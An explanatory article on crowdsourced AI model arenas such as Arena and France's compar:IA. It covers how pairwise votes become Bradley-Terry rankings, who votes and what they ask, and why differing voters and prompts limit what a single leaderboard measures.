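# Differences among voters and prompts in crowdsourced AI model arenas

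## What is a model arena, and how do its votes become a ranking?

A model arena is a public website where people compare answers from two AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Visitors ask their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site's operators turn the votes into one ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues built the largest such site, now called Arena, and describe it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). They built it because the questions in fixed tests of AI models can leak into the data that developers train on, and because many ordinary requests have no single right answer. An arena avoids both problems, but its ranking depends on who happens to visit, what they ask and which answers they like.

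### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to Arena's battle mode types a request (the prompt), such as asking for a cover letter for a job application. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with the same pair until a winner emerges. After the vote, Arena reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains. Arena calls each comparison a battle, and each battle yields one vote.

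Anonymity keeps a brand's reputation out of the result. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, which excludes votes from the mode in which visitors pick the two models. Visitors can still try to break the anonymity by asking a model who made it. Arena uses a classifier to find and discard such conversations, which removes less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena also caps the number of votes it keeps for very common prompts, which removes about another 10%, and since September 2025 it has excluded voters whose choices look arbitrary.

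In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a second source. It had been turning 10% of its ordinary chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Visitors in these battles can skip the vote but cannot declare a tie. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, so counting their votes changed the mix of prompts behind the ranking as well as the number of votes. Arena found that these voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects for both biases when it computes the scores.

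### From student project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began collecting votes in April 2023 and published their first leaderboard that May. The site began under LMSYS, a research collective, and moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It now earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

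Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024. By June 2026 the total had grown to more than 82 million votes, with 10 million monthly visitors, according to the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Those figures cover the whole platform, which also ranks models that make images and video, search the web or write software. The text leaderboard alone was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models on November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026).

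### From votes to scores

A simple percentage of wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Every competitor gets one score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores a and b:

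P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two models have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of winning. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each vote is a row of data and each AI model is a column. The row has +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and zero everywhere else, and the outcome is 1 if the left model won. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted chances unchanged, so the operators have to fix the zero point by convention. Anyone can rerun the calculation with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards.

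Arena reports scores on a scale borrowed from Elo, the rating system for chess players. On this scale, a lead of D points means odds of 10^(D/400) to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model. Until December 2023, Arena also used the Elo procedure, which adjusts two ratings after every game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Arena switched to fitting all the votes at once because this gave steadier ratings and better estimates of their uncertainty.

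| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% (10 to 1) |

These percentages are smaller than a ranked list suggests. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520, a gap that predicts a nearly even split of votes between them. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,305 points. Although it was 222 points below the leader, the formula still predicts that it would win about 22% of the votes in a direct match.

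Leads also add up, which lets one list cover hundreds of models. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should get 76% of the votes against C, even if no voter has compared the two.

A vote for a tie or for "both are bad" counts as half a win for each side. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this rule in *RSI Arena* for a smaller arena that they ran on Arena's method. Two excellent answers therefore affect the scores in the same way as two useless ones. The early scoring code worked this way too, and in an online discussion of it, *Human level representation?*, a commenter proposed counting "both are bad" as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI. Some older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties their own probability.

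Counting ties as half-wins matters because ties of both kinds made up 22% of the accepted votes in the first round of Huang and colleagues' arena. Half-wins pull the scores together. In November 2026, Arena's top text model scored 1526 with ties and 1550 without them, and its lead over the highest-ranked model outside the top eight was 29 points with ties and about 35 without. A "64% chance of winning" therefore means that wins plus half the ties are expected to make up 64% of the votes.

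**Uneven pairings.** Arena shows new models and top-voted models more often than others, partly because visitors want to see them. In data from Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo met Claude 2.1 3,053 times and the much weaker Llama 2 7B only 106 times. To keep common pairings from dominating, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. Arena adopted a revised version of this weighting in July 2025.

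The weights matter because the Bradley-Terry formula is an approximation. If it were exactly true, any mix of pairings would lead to the same scores in the long run, and the weights would make little difference. The weights also balance only the models, so a person who votes a hundred times still counts a hundred times, and a popular topic counts roughly as often as it comes up.

Voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' arena, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Style control adds variables to the regression for the differences between the two answers in length, headers, list items and bold text, so that the regression estimates the effect of style separately from the models' scores. In Huang and colleagues' first round, this adjustment reduced a 21-point lead to one point. Arena has shown style-controlled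 scores by default since May 2025.

### How certain the scores are

A different million votes would have given slightly different scores. The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary by drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then fitting the scores again, and repeating this process many times. Huang and colleagues do this 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Arena used the bootstrap until July 2025, then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing.

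More votes make the interval narrower, but slowly. In Arena's November 2026 table, the leading model had 1526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes and the runner-up had 1522 ± 5 on 20,779, so halving the uncertainty took almost five times the votes. Arena also uses the intervals to give each model a "rank spread", the range from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The leader's spread was 1 to 3, while a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in 24th place on about 4,000 votes, had a spread of 9 to 50.

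Chiang and colleagues note that, with a suitable formula, these intervals remain valid even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, they surround the best-fitting set of scores for the whole pool of votes. The intervals can be very narrow even if those scores describe no particular voter well.

### Why two votes on the same pair can differ

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the voter or the prompt. Each model gets one score, which is assumed to hold whether the voter is a lawyer or a teenager, and whether the prompt asks for a poem or help with a broken spreadsheet. This is the most important assumption for interpreting an arena ranking. When it fails, the fit still produces a score for each model, but that score is roughly an average over the people who voted and the prompts they wrote.

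Real votes on the same two models differ for three reasons. The first is the prompt, because a model that writes fine cover letters may be poor at repairing code. The second is taste, because two people who see the same prompt and answers may want different things, such as warmth or brevity. The third is chance, because the quality of a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, and a voter who hardly cares may click either button. The Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as chance. Fang and colleagues describe an equivalent model in which a random amount is added to each competitor's score at every comparison and the higher total wins.

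The same score can come from very different patterns of votes. Suppose model A wins 64% of a large number of votes against model B. A might be slightly better at everything, with a 64% chance of winning each vote. Or 64% of the prompts might be of a kind that A always wins, and the rest of a kind that it always loses. Or 64% of voters might always like A's manner, while the others never do. In all three cases A leads by 100 points, and the confidence interval is also the same if every vote comes from a new voter with a new prompt. But the advice to users differs. In the first case, everyone should use A. In the other two, B is clearly the better choice more than a third of the time.

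We cannot tell from the total number of wins which of these is true. It would help to have several people judge the same pair of answers, but on Arena's text leaderboard only the person who wrote the prompt votes on it. The people who ask about code are therefore also the people who judge the answers about code, which makes the effect of the prompt hard to separate from the effect of the voter's taste. For a while, Arena's video leaderboards also let other members of its online community vote on a prompt, but in March 2026 Arena limited that vote to the person who wrote it.

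Researchers can sort the votes by kind of prompt or voter and fit scores for each group separately, but small groups' scores differ by chance alone. For example, the leading model's score has an interval of ±10 points, based on 4,273 votes. If those votes were divided at random into ten equal groups, each group's score would have an interval of roughly ±32 points, and two groups' scores could easily differ by 40 points with no difference between their voters or prompts.

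## Who votes, and what do they ask?

Researchers have almost no record of who votes on Arena, and they would need one to sort votes by kind of voter. They know more about the prompts, because Arena has published large samples of them.

### The voters

Arena's voters select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by choosing to vote. Angelopoulos counted more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes on the platform, or between eight and nine conversations per vote. Some of these conversations involved only one model, so the visitor had nothing to vote on. In others, the visitor presumably read two answers and left without voting.

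Most voters cast only a few votes. By January 2024, users in Chiang and colleagues' data had averaged fewer than three each. The researchers identified users by IP address, the number that marks a network connection, so people sharing a university network can count as one voter, and someone who votes from home and from a phone can count as two.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a later count, based on a log of votes that LMSYS released in August 2024. The log contains about 1.8 million votes from 491,867 of these identifiers, an average of 3.7 each. In the 1.26 million votes that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, while the other 99% averaged about 2.5 votes each. A typical voter in the most active 1% therefore influences the ranking as much as twenty or more occasional voters.

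The site has grown much larger since then. A company press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, reported 5 million monthly users in 150 countries in January 2026, and Angelopoulos put the number at twice that by June. Both figures count visitors, and far fewer people may vote. Most of the research covers voters from 2023 and 2024, so after this growth its findings may not hold for today's voters.

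No survey of Arena's voters seems to exist, and nobody outside the company can say how old they are, where they live, what they do for a living or how many are women. The company may know a little, since LMArena's *Privacy Policy* includes age, city and country in its categories of personal data, but LMArena tells visitors that it shares only conversations and votes.

Nobody has measured who the voters are, so descriptions of them are guesses. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like to try out new language models. The blog Dataku estimates that at least 80% of voters are male and describes them as disproportionately technical, but gives no source for either claim. These guesses are plausible for a site devoted to comparing AI models, but the prompts offer only weak support. About a quarter of those in the 2025 sample described below involved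 code, which is a large share, but many people who ask for code are not developers. To learn how preferences differ between groups, researchers have had to recruit their own panels. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) used 23,404 paid participants whose age, ethnicity and politics were known.

### The prompts

In July 2025 LMArena released about 140,000 conversations, with their votes, that it had collected since April 17. The company's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes what people asked. The shares below cover only the site's new interface, which launched on May 27.

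| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37% |
| Coding | 26% |
| Instruction following | 21% |
| Multi-turn (more than one exchange) | 18% |
| Long query | 13% |
| Creative writing | 12% |
| Math | 7% |

The shares add up to 134% because the categories overlap. A long request to repair a program under strict conditions could fall into four of them. "Hard" is a separate label that a language model assigns using criteria such as specificity and the need for problem solving.

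These categories are broad, and an earlier analysis by Chiang and colleagues gives a better idea of what people type. They used software to group prompts with similar meanings and had GPT-4 Turbo name the groups. The largest of the 600 topics, word play, made up only 1% of the prompts. Other leading topics were emails and letters (0.8%), poetry (0.8%), sport (0.8%), cooking (0.7%), database queries (0.5%), jokes (0.5%) and pet care (0.4%). Chiang and colleagues reasonably took the many small topics as a sign of diversity, but topic size depends on how finely the software divides the prompts. A coarser grouping would have merged several coding topics into one large topic.

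The share of prompts in English has also fallen. English accounted for 77% of the conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024, but 57% of Chen and colleagues' 1.26 million votes, most of which came from the first eight months of 2024. By summer 2025 the share was slightly more than half, with over 100 other languages making up the rest. Different methods of detecting language could explain some of the 20-point drop, but hardly all of it. Language is the closest thing to information about voters in the public data, and it suggests that Arena's voters changed a great deal within a year.

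Some prompts recur often. Chiang and colleagues found users who had typed little besides "hi". In the 2023–24 log, 115,020 of the 1.26 million votes, or 9%, were on prompts that LMSYS had flagged as very frequent. Voters rejected both answers to these prompts only 11% of the time, compared with 17% for all prompts. This is a good reason for Arena's cap on common prompts, since a ranking that counted every repeat would give extra weight to requests that most models handle acceptably.

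### How the labels change the shares

A category's share also depends on which model labels the prompts. Arena uses a language model to check each prompt against one category at a time. In 2025 Arena replaced Meta's older Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek V3 for this task, and the measured share of instruction-following prompts dropped sharply. Arena attributes most of the drop to the new model.

The company had tested both labellers on a small set of prompts. It asked four other language models to label each prompt and counted a label as correct if at least two of them assigned it. By this standard, Llama assigned the instruction-following label far too often, and DeepSeek assigned it a little too rarely. Only 57% of the prompts that Llama gave the label deserved it (its precision), but Llama found 89% of all the prompts that deserved it (its recall). DeepSeek's precision was 89% and its recall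 70%.

The size of the effect can be calculated from these figures. The share of prompts that receive a label equals the reference share multiplied by recall and divided by precision, and the reference share can be worked out by also using each labeller's published accuracy. For the test prompts, the results are roughly as follows.

| Category | Reference | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
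| Instruction following | 18% | 28% | 14% |
| Hard prompts | 41% | 26% | 31% |
| Math | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 11% | 11% | 11% |

On the same prompts, the switch would halve the share labelled as instruction following and raise the share labelled as hard by about a fifth. LMArena also reported a substantial rise in hard prompts over this period, and at least part of that rise probably came from the change of labeller. Both labellers label the same share of prompts as creative writing, so the reported fall in that category more likely reflects a change in what people asked or in which votes LMArena counted.

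The reference labels can't be treated as ground truth either, because they depend on how many of the four models the company required to agree. If it had required three, every reference share would have been the same or smaller. DeepSeek labelled 37% of live prompts hard, but if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on them as it did in the test, the share would be about half by the reference standard. These labelling problems affect the category leaderboards and any claim that Arena's users have started to ask harder questions, but not the pooled ranking, which uses no labels.

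### Later rounds of a conversation

With the new interface, visitors could vote, see the models' names and then ask a follow-up question. Arena draws two new models for the follow-up and shows both of them the winning answer from the previous round, as if it were their own earlier reply. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model is shown the previous answer from its side of the screen. LMArena calls a vote's position in such a session its evaluation order. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

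All of these votes count towards the scores, and the later ones favour different models from the first ones. When LMArena added the later rounds to the first ones, scores fell for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and all of Google's Gemini models. Scores rose for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena scores are relative, so some of the gains may result from other models' losses.

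LMArena suspected that the inherited answer was responsible. When the previous winner was also a Gemini model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results dropped much less between the first round and the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's dropped even less. LMArena concluded that Gemini models do better when they continue from text by other Gemini models.

This comparison cannot rule out another explanation. A voter who has just chosen a Gemini answer is more likely than average to like Gemini's style, or to be asking about something Gemini does well. Such a voter would tend to choose Gemini again in the next round even if the inherited text made no difference. The pattern would then be evidence of real differences between voters or prompts, which the Bradley-Terry model leaves out. The same check on OpenAI's models gave mixed results. Arena could settle the question with an experiment that passes on one of the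 two previous answers at random instead of always passing on the winner.

Later rounds also make the votes less independent. Someone who asks ten follow-up questions about the same spreadsheet casts eleven votes on nearly the same problem, all reflecting the same taste. A confidence interval calculated as if these votes were independent will be too narrow. LMArena avoided this problem in the category shares above by counting only the first vote of each session.

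### Voters who became harder to please

Voters can also change over time. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes the company has altered the model. Chen and colleagues asked whether the people judging it had changed as well.

The analysis required models that had stayed the same. From the 2023–24 log, it kept 33 versions that developers publish under a fixed name, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. It excluded 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that a company can attach to a newer model without notice. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024.

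For each pair, Chen and colleagues estimated how often voters chose "both are bad", and then fitted one monthly trend for all pairs:

share of "both are bad" = the pair's own level + b × months since May 2023

Because every pair has its own level, b depends only on changes in the verdicts on the same two models. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%. In a simpler comparison of the fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the share rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

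This does not show up in the site's totals. Across all battles, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The available models had become much better over that period, but stricter verdicts offset the improvement.

Chen and colleagues then tried to explain the rise in other ways. Each row of the table below is a separate estimate.

| What they compared | Rise in "both are bad" per month, in points |
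|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, allowing for language, code, math and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with one exchange | 1.30 |
| Only dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Only periods between changes to the website | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes of newcomers, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

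The last three rows matter most for understanding who votes. Votes from the same identifiers became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, so sceptics replacing enthusiasts cannot fully explain the change. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI, on Arena or elsewhere. They found no sign that seeing a strong model in one battle made a voter harsher in the next, so any such adjustment must be gradual.

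Harder prompts remain the most serious rival explanation. The log has no prompt text, so Chen and colleagues could only use labels to allow for difficulty, and a label such as "problem solving" covers both a school exercise and a research question. People who learn what AI can do may well ask harder questions within the same category. The obvious check is to look at recurring prompts, for which the estimate was 1.61 points a month. That is almost the same as the main result, but with a standard error of 0.96 it is also compatible with no rise. Chen and colleagues also found the drift in nearly all of the models with enough votes to test. This counts against the idea that particular companies had quietly degraded their models, but not against harder prompts, which would hurt every model at once.

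I would be wrong to call the case closed on either side, but the comparison of relative verdicts does not depend on it.

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger of the two models 66.5% of the time. This share showed no trend from January to August, although voters came to reject both answers more often.

Rising standards can still change the scores, because Arena counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose that 64% of the votes on a pair have a winner and the stronger model wins 66.5% of those. Counting the rest as half-wins gives it 61% of the points, a lead of about 75 on the Arena scale. If only 50% of the votes have a winner, the lead shrinks to about 58, even though neither the models nor the voters' preferences between them have changed.

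### A French electorate

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened an arena called compar:IA in October 2024, partly to collect French text and preferences for training AI models. Its voting procedure is close to Arena's, but it draws a different public. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had received more than 600,000 prompts, 250,000 votes and 300,000 visitors by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French and 9% in English.

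Schools and universities use the site widely. PIX, a national digital-skills programme, has built it into its AI course, which the team expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. Educational use may be why science and technology (18%) and education (14%) are the largest topics. Law and health each account for about 3%. Termignon and colleagues suspect that people avoid asking confidential work questions because the site may publish anything they type. The same worry could discourage people from entering professional prompts on Arena, which also shares conversations.

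Even so, compar:IA's operators know no more about individual voters than outsiders know about Arena's. They ask for no account and collect no age, profession or level of education, to protect privacy and make it easy to take part. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that the operators therefore cannot reweight the votes to match the French population, or tell whether a particular group is behind a model's success.

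That became a public issue in November 2025, when the government published its first ranking. A French model, Mistral Medium 3.1, came first, ahead of two of Google's lighter models, and the best OpenAI model came seventh. LeBigData's *La France dévoile son classement des IA... et c'est du gros bullshit* objected that nobody could say whether the voters were experts, students or casual users. The voters could not see the models' names, so patriotism is not an obvious explanation. They may have liked Mistral's French or the layout of its answers.

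There is some evidence that layout affects votes. On July 27, 2026, compar:IA's live ranking placed a Mistral Medium model second on raw votes but 28th after adjusting for length and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), who recorded these positions in *What Wins a Vote?*, caution that the adjustment may remove real quality along with bias, because a well-organised answer can be better.

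Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French ranking with Arena's. For the 49 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation with Arena's ranking for French prompts alone was no higher, at 0.78 on 40 models. Language may still matter, because Arena has far fewer votes in French than in all languages together, and the extra noise lowers the correlation. The two sites also differ in more than their voters. On compar:IA, 19% of the analysed votes came from pairs of models that the visitor had picked, which Arena excludes, and for a time the site ran open models without the standing instructions that commercial models usually receive. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation how much of the disagreement comes from French voters' tastes.

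## What does one overall ranking measure when voters and prompts differ?

Suppose an arena receives only coding and creative-writing prompts, and model A beats model B on 60% of the coding prompts and 42% of the creative-writing prompts. If 30% of the prompts involve code, A wins 47.4% of the votes (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 42%) and trails B by 18 rating points. If 60% involve code, A wins 52.8% and leads by 19. A overtakes B when coding's share of prompts passes about 44%, even though the models and the voters' preferences stay the same.

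| Share of coding prompts | A's share of the votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.0% | −56 |
| 30% | 47.4% | −18 |
| 44.4% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 52.8% | +19 |
| 100% | 60.0% | +70 |

Near an even split, each additional percentage point of coding prompts adds about 1.25 points to A's lead. For a pair of models as different as these, a shift of six percentage points in the prompt mix would change the gap by more than the seven points that separated Arena's top two models on November 22, 2026. The confidence interval doesn't account for this effect because it covers only random sampling error. Another million votes with 30% coding prompts would therefore just narrow the interval around A's lead of −18.

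The 18-point gap also doesn't match what either group of users should see on this site, which is a 70-point lead for A among programmers and a 56-point lead for B among novelists. The arithmetic is the same if the two groups are voters who like detailed answers and voters who like short ones, instead of two kinds of prompt.

### More votes, less benefit

A vote records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. Suppose that model A is better in 70% of cases by 1 unit and model B is better in the other 30% by 3 units, where one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale is about 174 Arena points. B is better by 0.2 units on average, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. But A gets 73.1% of the votes where it is one unit better and 4.7% where it is three units worse, so it wins 52.6% of the votes overall and leads by 18 Arena points.

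This happens because the logistic curve flattens as a model's advantage grows. The first unit of advantage raises a model's share of the votes from 50% to 73%, but the third raises it only from 88% to 95%. A model that is vastly better for some people therefore gets only slightly more of their votes than one that is clearly better.

More discerning voters would make this worse. If everyone always chose the answer that was better for them, A would win 70% of the votes. If voters were half as sensitive to the differences, B would win with 51%, because their chance of choosing an answer would rise almost in proportion to how much better it was for them.

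### The Borda count behind the scores

The same problem arises when companies train chatbots on human choices. They fit a preference model, usually based on the Bradley-Terry formula, to predict which answer people will like. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what such a model learns when the data leave out "hidden context", which is anything unrecorded that affects the choices, such as who the voter is or what standard they apply.

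The fitted scores provably put the options in the same order as a Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them on each ballot. Here, the equivalent of a candidate's point total is an option's average chance of beating the other options.

The best Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, a model's predicted wins rise with its score, so the model with the higher average win rate must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score that can vary freely for each model. Arena has finite data and uneven pairings, but it weights the votes to imitate equal pairings, so its order should be close to a Borda order.

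The order of two models can therefore depend on a third. Suppose again that A wins 52.6% of its votes against B. A model C joins, and B beats C 80% of the time while A beats C 60% of the time. A's average win rate is 56.3% and B's is 63.7%, so B ranks first even though A still wins most of their direct matches. This could not happen if the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly true, because A would then beat C slightly more than 80% of the time.

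Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary chatbot that advises college applicants. Its developers ask users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other information, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This helps the majority a little, but poorer students miss advice that might have decided whether they could afford college.

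The researchers also tested the result on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was always worth its own number, while an option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number half of the time and nothing the other half. Each option's average value was therefore its own number. An ordinary preference model nevertheless learned scores that followed the Borda count rather than the averages. By the Borda formula, the option 0.95 ranks level with the option 0.425, which is worth less than half as much on average.

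Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted order does match the order of average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. Ordinary bell-shaped noise meets this condition. The 70–30 example does not, because one option benefits many people slightly and the other benefits fewer people greatly. An arena's operators would have to know how strongly people feel to tell whether the condition holds.

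Whether average benefit is the right goal is also debatable. It requires comparing one person's gain with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A majority count at least stops a few voters with very strong preferences from deciding the order. But the votes alone cannot show that the top model is the one that helps people most.

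### What one vote per person leaves out

Changing how votes are counted cannot fix this if each person votes only once. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* for voters who each follow their own Bradley-Terry formula. In their setting, each person values each model between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how strongly differences in value affect votes. At β = 5, a person who values one model at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

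Their proof uses an example in which votes split evenly between every pair of models. With β = 5, about 20% of people value a special model at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special model at 0 and every other model at 0.1. The minority's strong preferences exactly offset the majority's weak ones in the votes, even though the special model's average value is 0.20 and each of the others averages 0.08. No one could identify the special model from the votes alone, however many people took part.

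Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the ratio between the best available average value and the average value of the model that a method chooses. With one comparison per person and many models, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. For the Borda order, and so for a Bradley-Terry leaderboard, they prove that the worst case can never exceed the square of this number, about 6.4. They also show that for large β it is at least about β itself, twice the limit for the best methods. Other ways of aggregating votes can therefore reduce the worst case, but none can remove it.

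These results limit what anyone can guarantee. They don't measure how far Arena's ranking is from the order of average benefit, and a real crowd is unlikely to balance as perfectly as the one in the proof. Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Arena and also show that distortion can be unlimited if some pairs of models are compared far more often than others. Arena does pick new and highly ranked models more often, but its weights are meant to correct that imbalance, so this result is mainly a problem for rankings fitted without them.

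### How many repeated votes would be enough?

Repeated votes from the same person on the same task would provide more information. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many are necessary. They treat each combination of a person and a task as a context, and ask for several independent votes on the same two models in each context.

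The 70–30 example shows why this helps. A wins 52.6% of the votes in that crowd, even though B is better on average. A would win the same share in a second crowd where every voter mildly prefers A and has a 52.6% chance of choosing it, but there A is better on average. The two crowds can't be distinguished if each person votes only once. If each person votes twice, A wins both votes 37% of the time in the first crowd and 28% of the time in the second.

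Two votes per context are not always enough, because different crowds can produce the same distribution of vote pairs. With d votes per context, we can estimate the average of A's win chance, of its square, and so on up to its d-th power. Each person's benefit is the logarithm of the odds, which no finite list of powers reproduces exactly, but each extra power shrinks the remaining error by a roughly constant factor. Aiyer and Shao proved that the number of votes needed per context grows as log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average benefit between any two models. They also found methods that succeed with that many votes. Halving the gap adds a roughly fixed number of votes per context.

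The number of votes needed depends heavily on the method. The obvious method, which estimates each person's benefit within the allowed range and averages the estimates, can need votes in proportion to 1/gap², so halving the gap quadruples the number. This is because its estimates can be biased when someone's true preference is already the strongest allowed. Errors can then only lower the estimate, and averaging over more people does not cancel them. One of the better methods drops the limits and replaces the logarithms with sums of fractions. It scores three wins out of three, which would give infinite log-odds, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, before dividing by β.

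Another method draws the number of votes for each context at random, and large numbers are rare. In simulations with five models, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 votes per context as the gap shrank from 0.06 to 0.002. Aiyer and Shao also built a simulated crowd from LMArena's 2025 data by fitting separate scores to 30 clusters of prompts. When they changed the prompt mix to make the problem harder, the obvious method could need many more repetitions, while the better methods still performed well. All of this assumes that β is known and that a person's repeated votes are independent.

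That last assumption is hard to satisfy with people. Someone who sees the same two answers twice will probably remember the first verdict and repeat it. Gölz and colleagues point out that such verdicts can be perfectly correlated, in which case the second vote adds no information. An arena could have the models write fresh answers each time, but the visitor would have to judge the same request repeatedly, and the site would have to hide the models' names until the visitor had finished, which Arena does not do.

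The votes are also spread too thinly across users, prompts and models. Aiyer and Shao note that early Arena users averaged fewer than three votes each, usually on different prompts and different models.

### Can a divided crowd still fit one score?

The Bradley-Terry model can fit votes perfectly even when voters disagree. In the coin-toss crowd of Gölz and colleagues, the minority and the majority want opposite things, but every pair of models splits the vote evenly, so equal scores for all models predict every win rate exactly.

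Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a fit. Each model must have a positive strength h such that, for every pair that meets,

(A's wins over B) / (B's wins over A) = h(A) / h(B)

This means that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues also show that win rates fit this pattern if and only if drawing winners and losers independently, each from its own list of probabilities, could have produced them. The condition applies only to the pooled results, so people with very different tastes may together satisfy it if their differences happen to balance.

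When a crowd contains several types of voter, model A's overall chance of beating model B is the average of the types' chances, weighted by the number of voters of each type. Within each type, the odds of A beating C may equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, but this usually stops being true after averaging. In an extreme case, a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

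A single overall ranking can also fail in many smaller ways. Arena's text leaderboard listed 427 models in November 2026, which form 90,951 possible pairs. As Fang and colleagues explain, each pair could have its own win rate, but Bradley-Terry gives each model only one score, and only 426 of those scores can vary freely.

If the condition fails, the fit finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates, giving more weight to pairs that meet more often. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial choices between 16 items, generated from a true Bradley-Terry model and from an altered version that did not follow the formula but had the same closest fit. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the same target in both cases. The predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the true model and 6.6 for the altered one. More votes made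 the scores more certain but could not remove the error caused by the formula.

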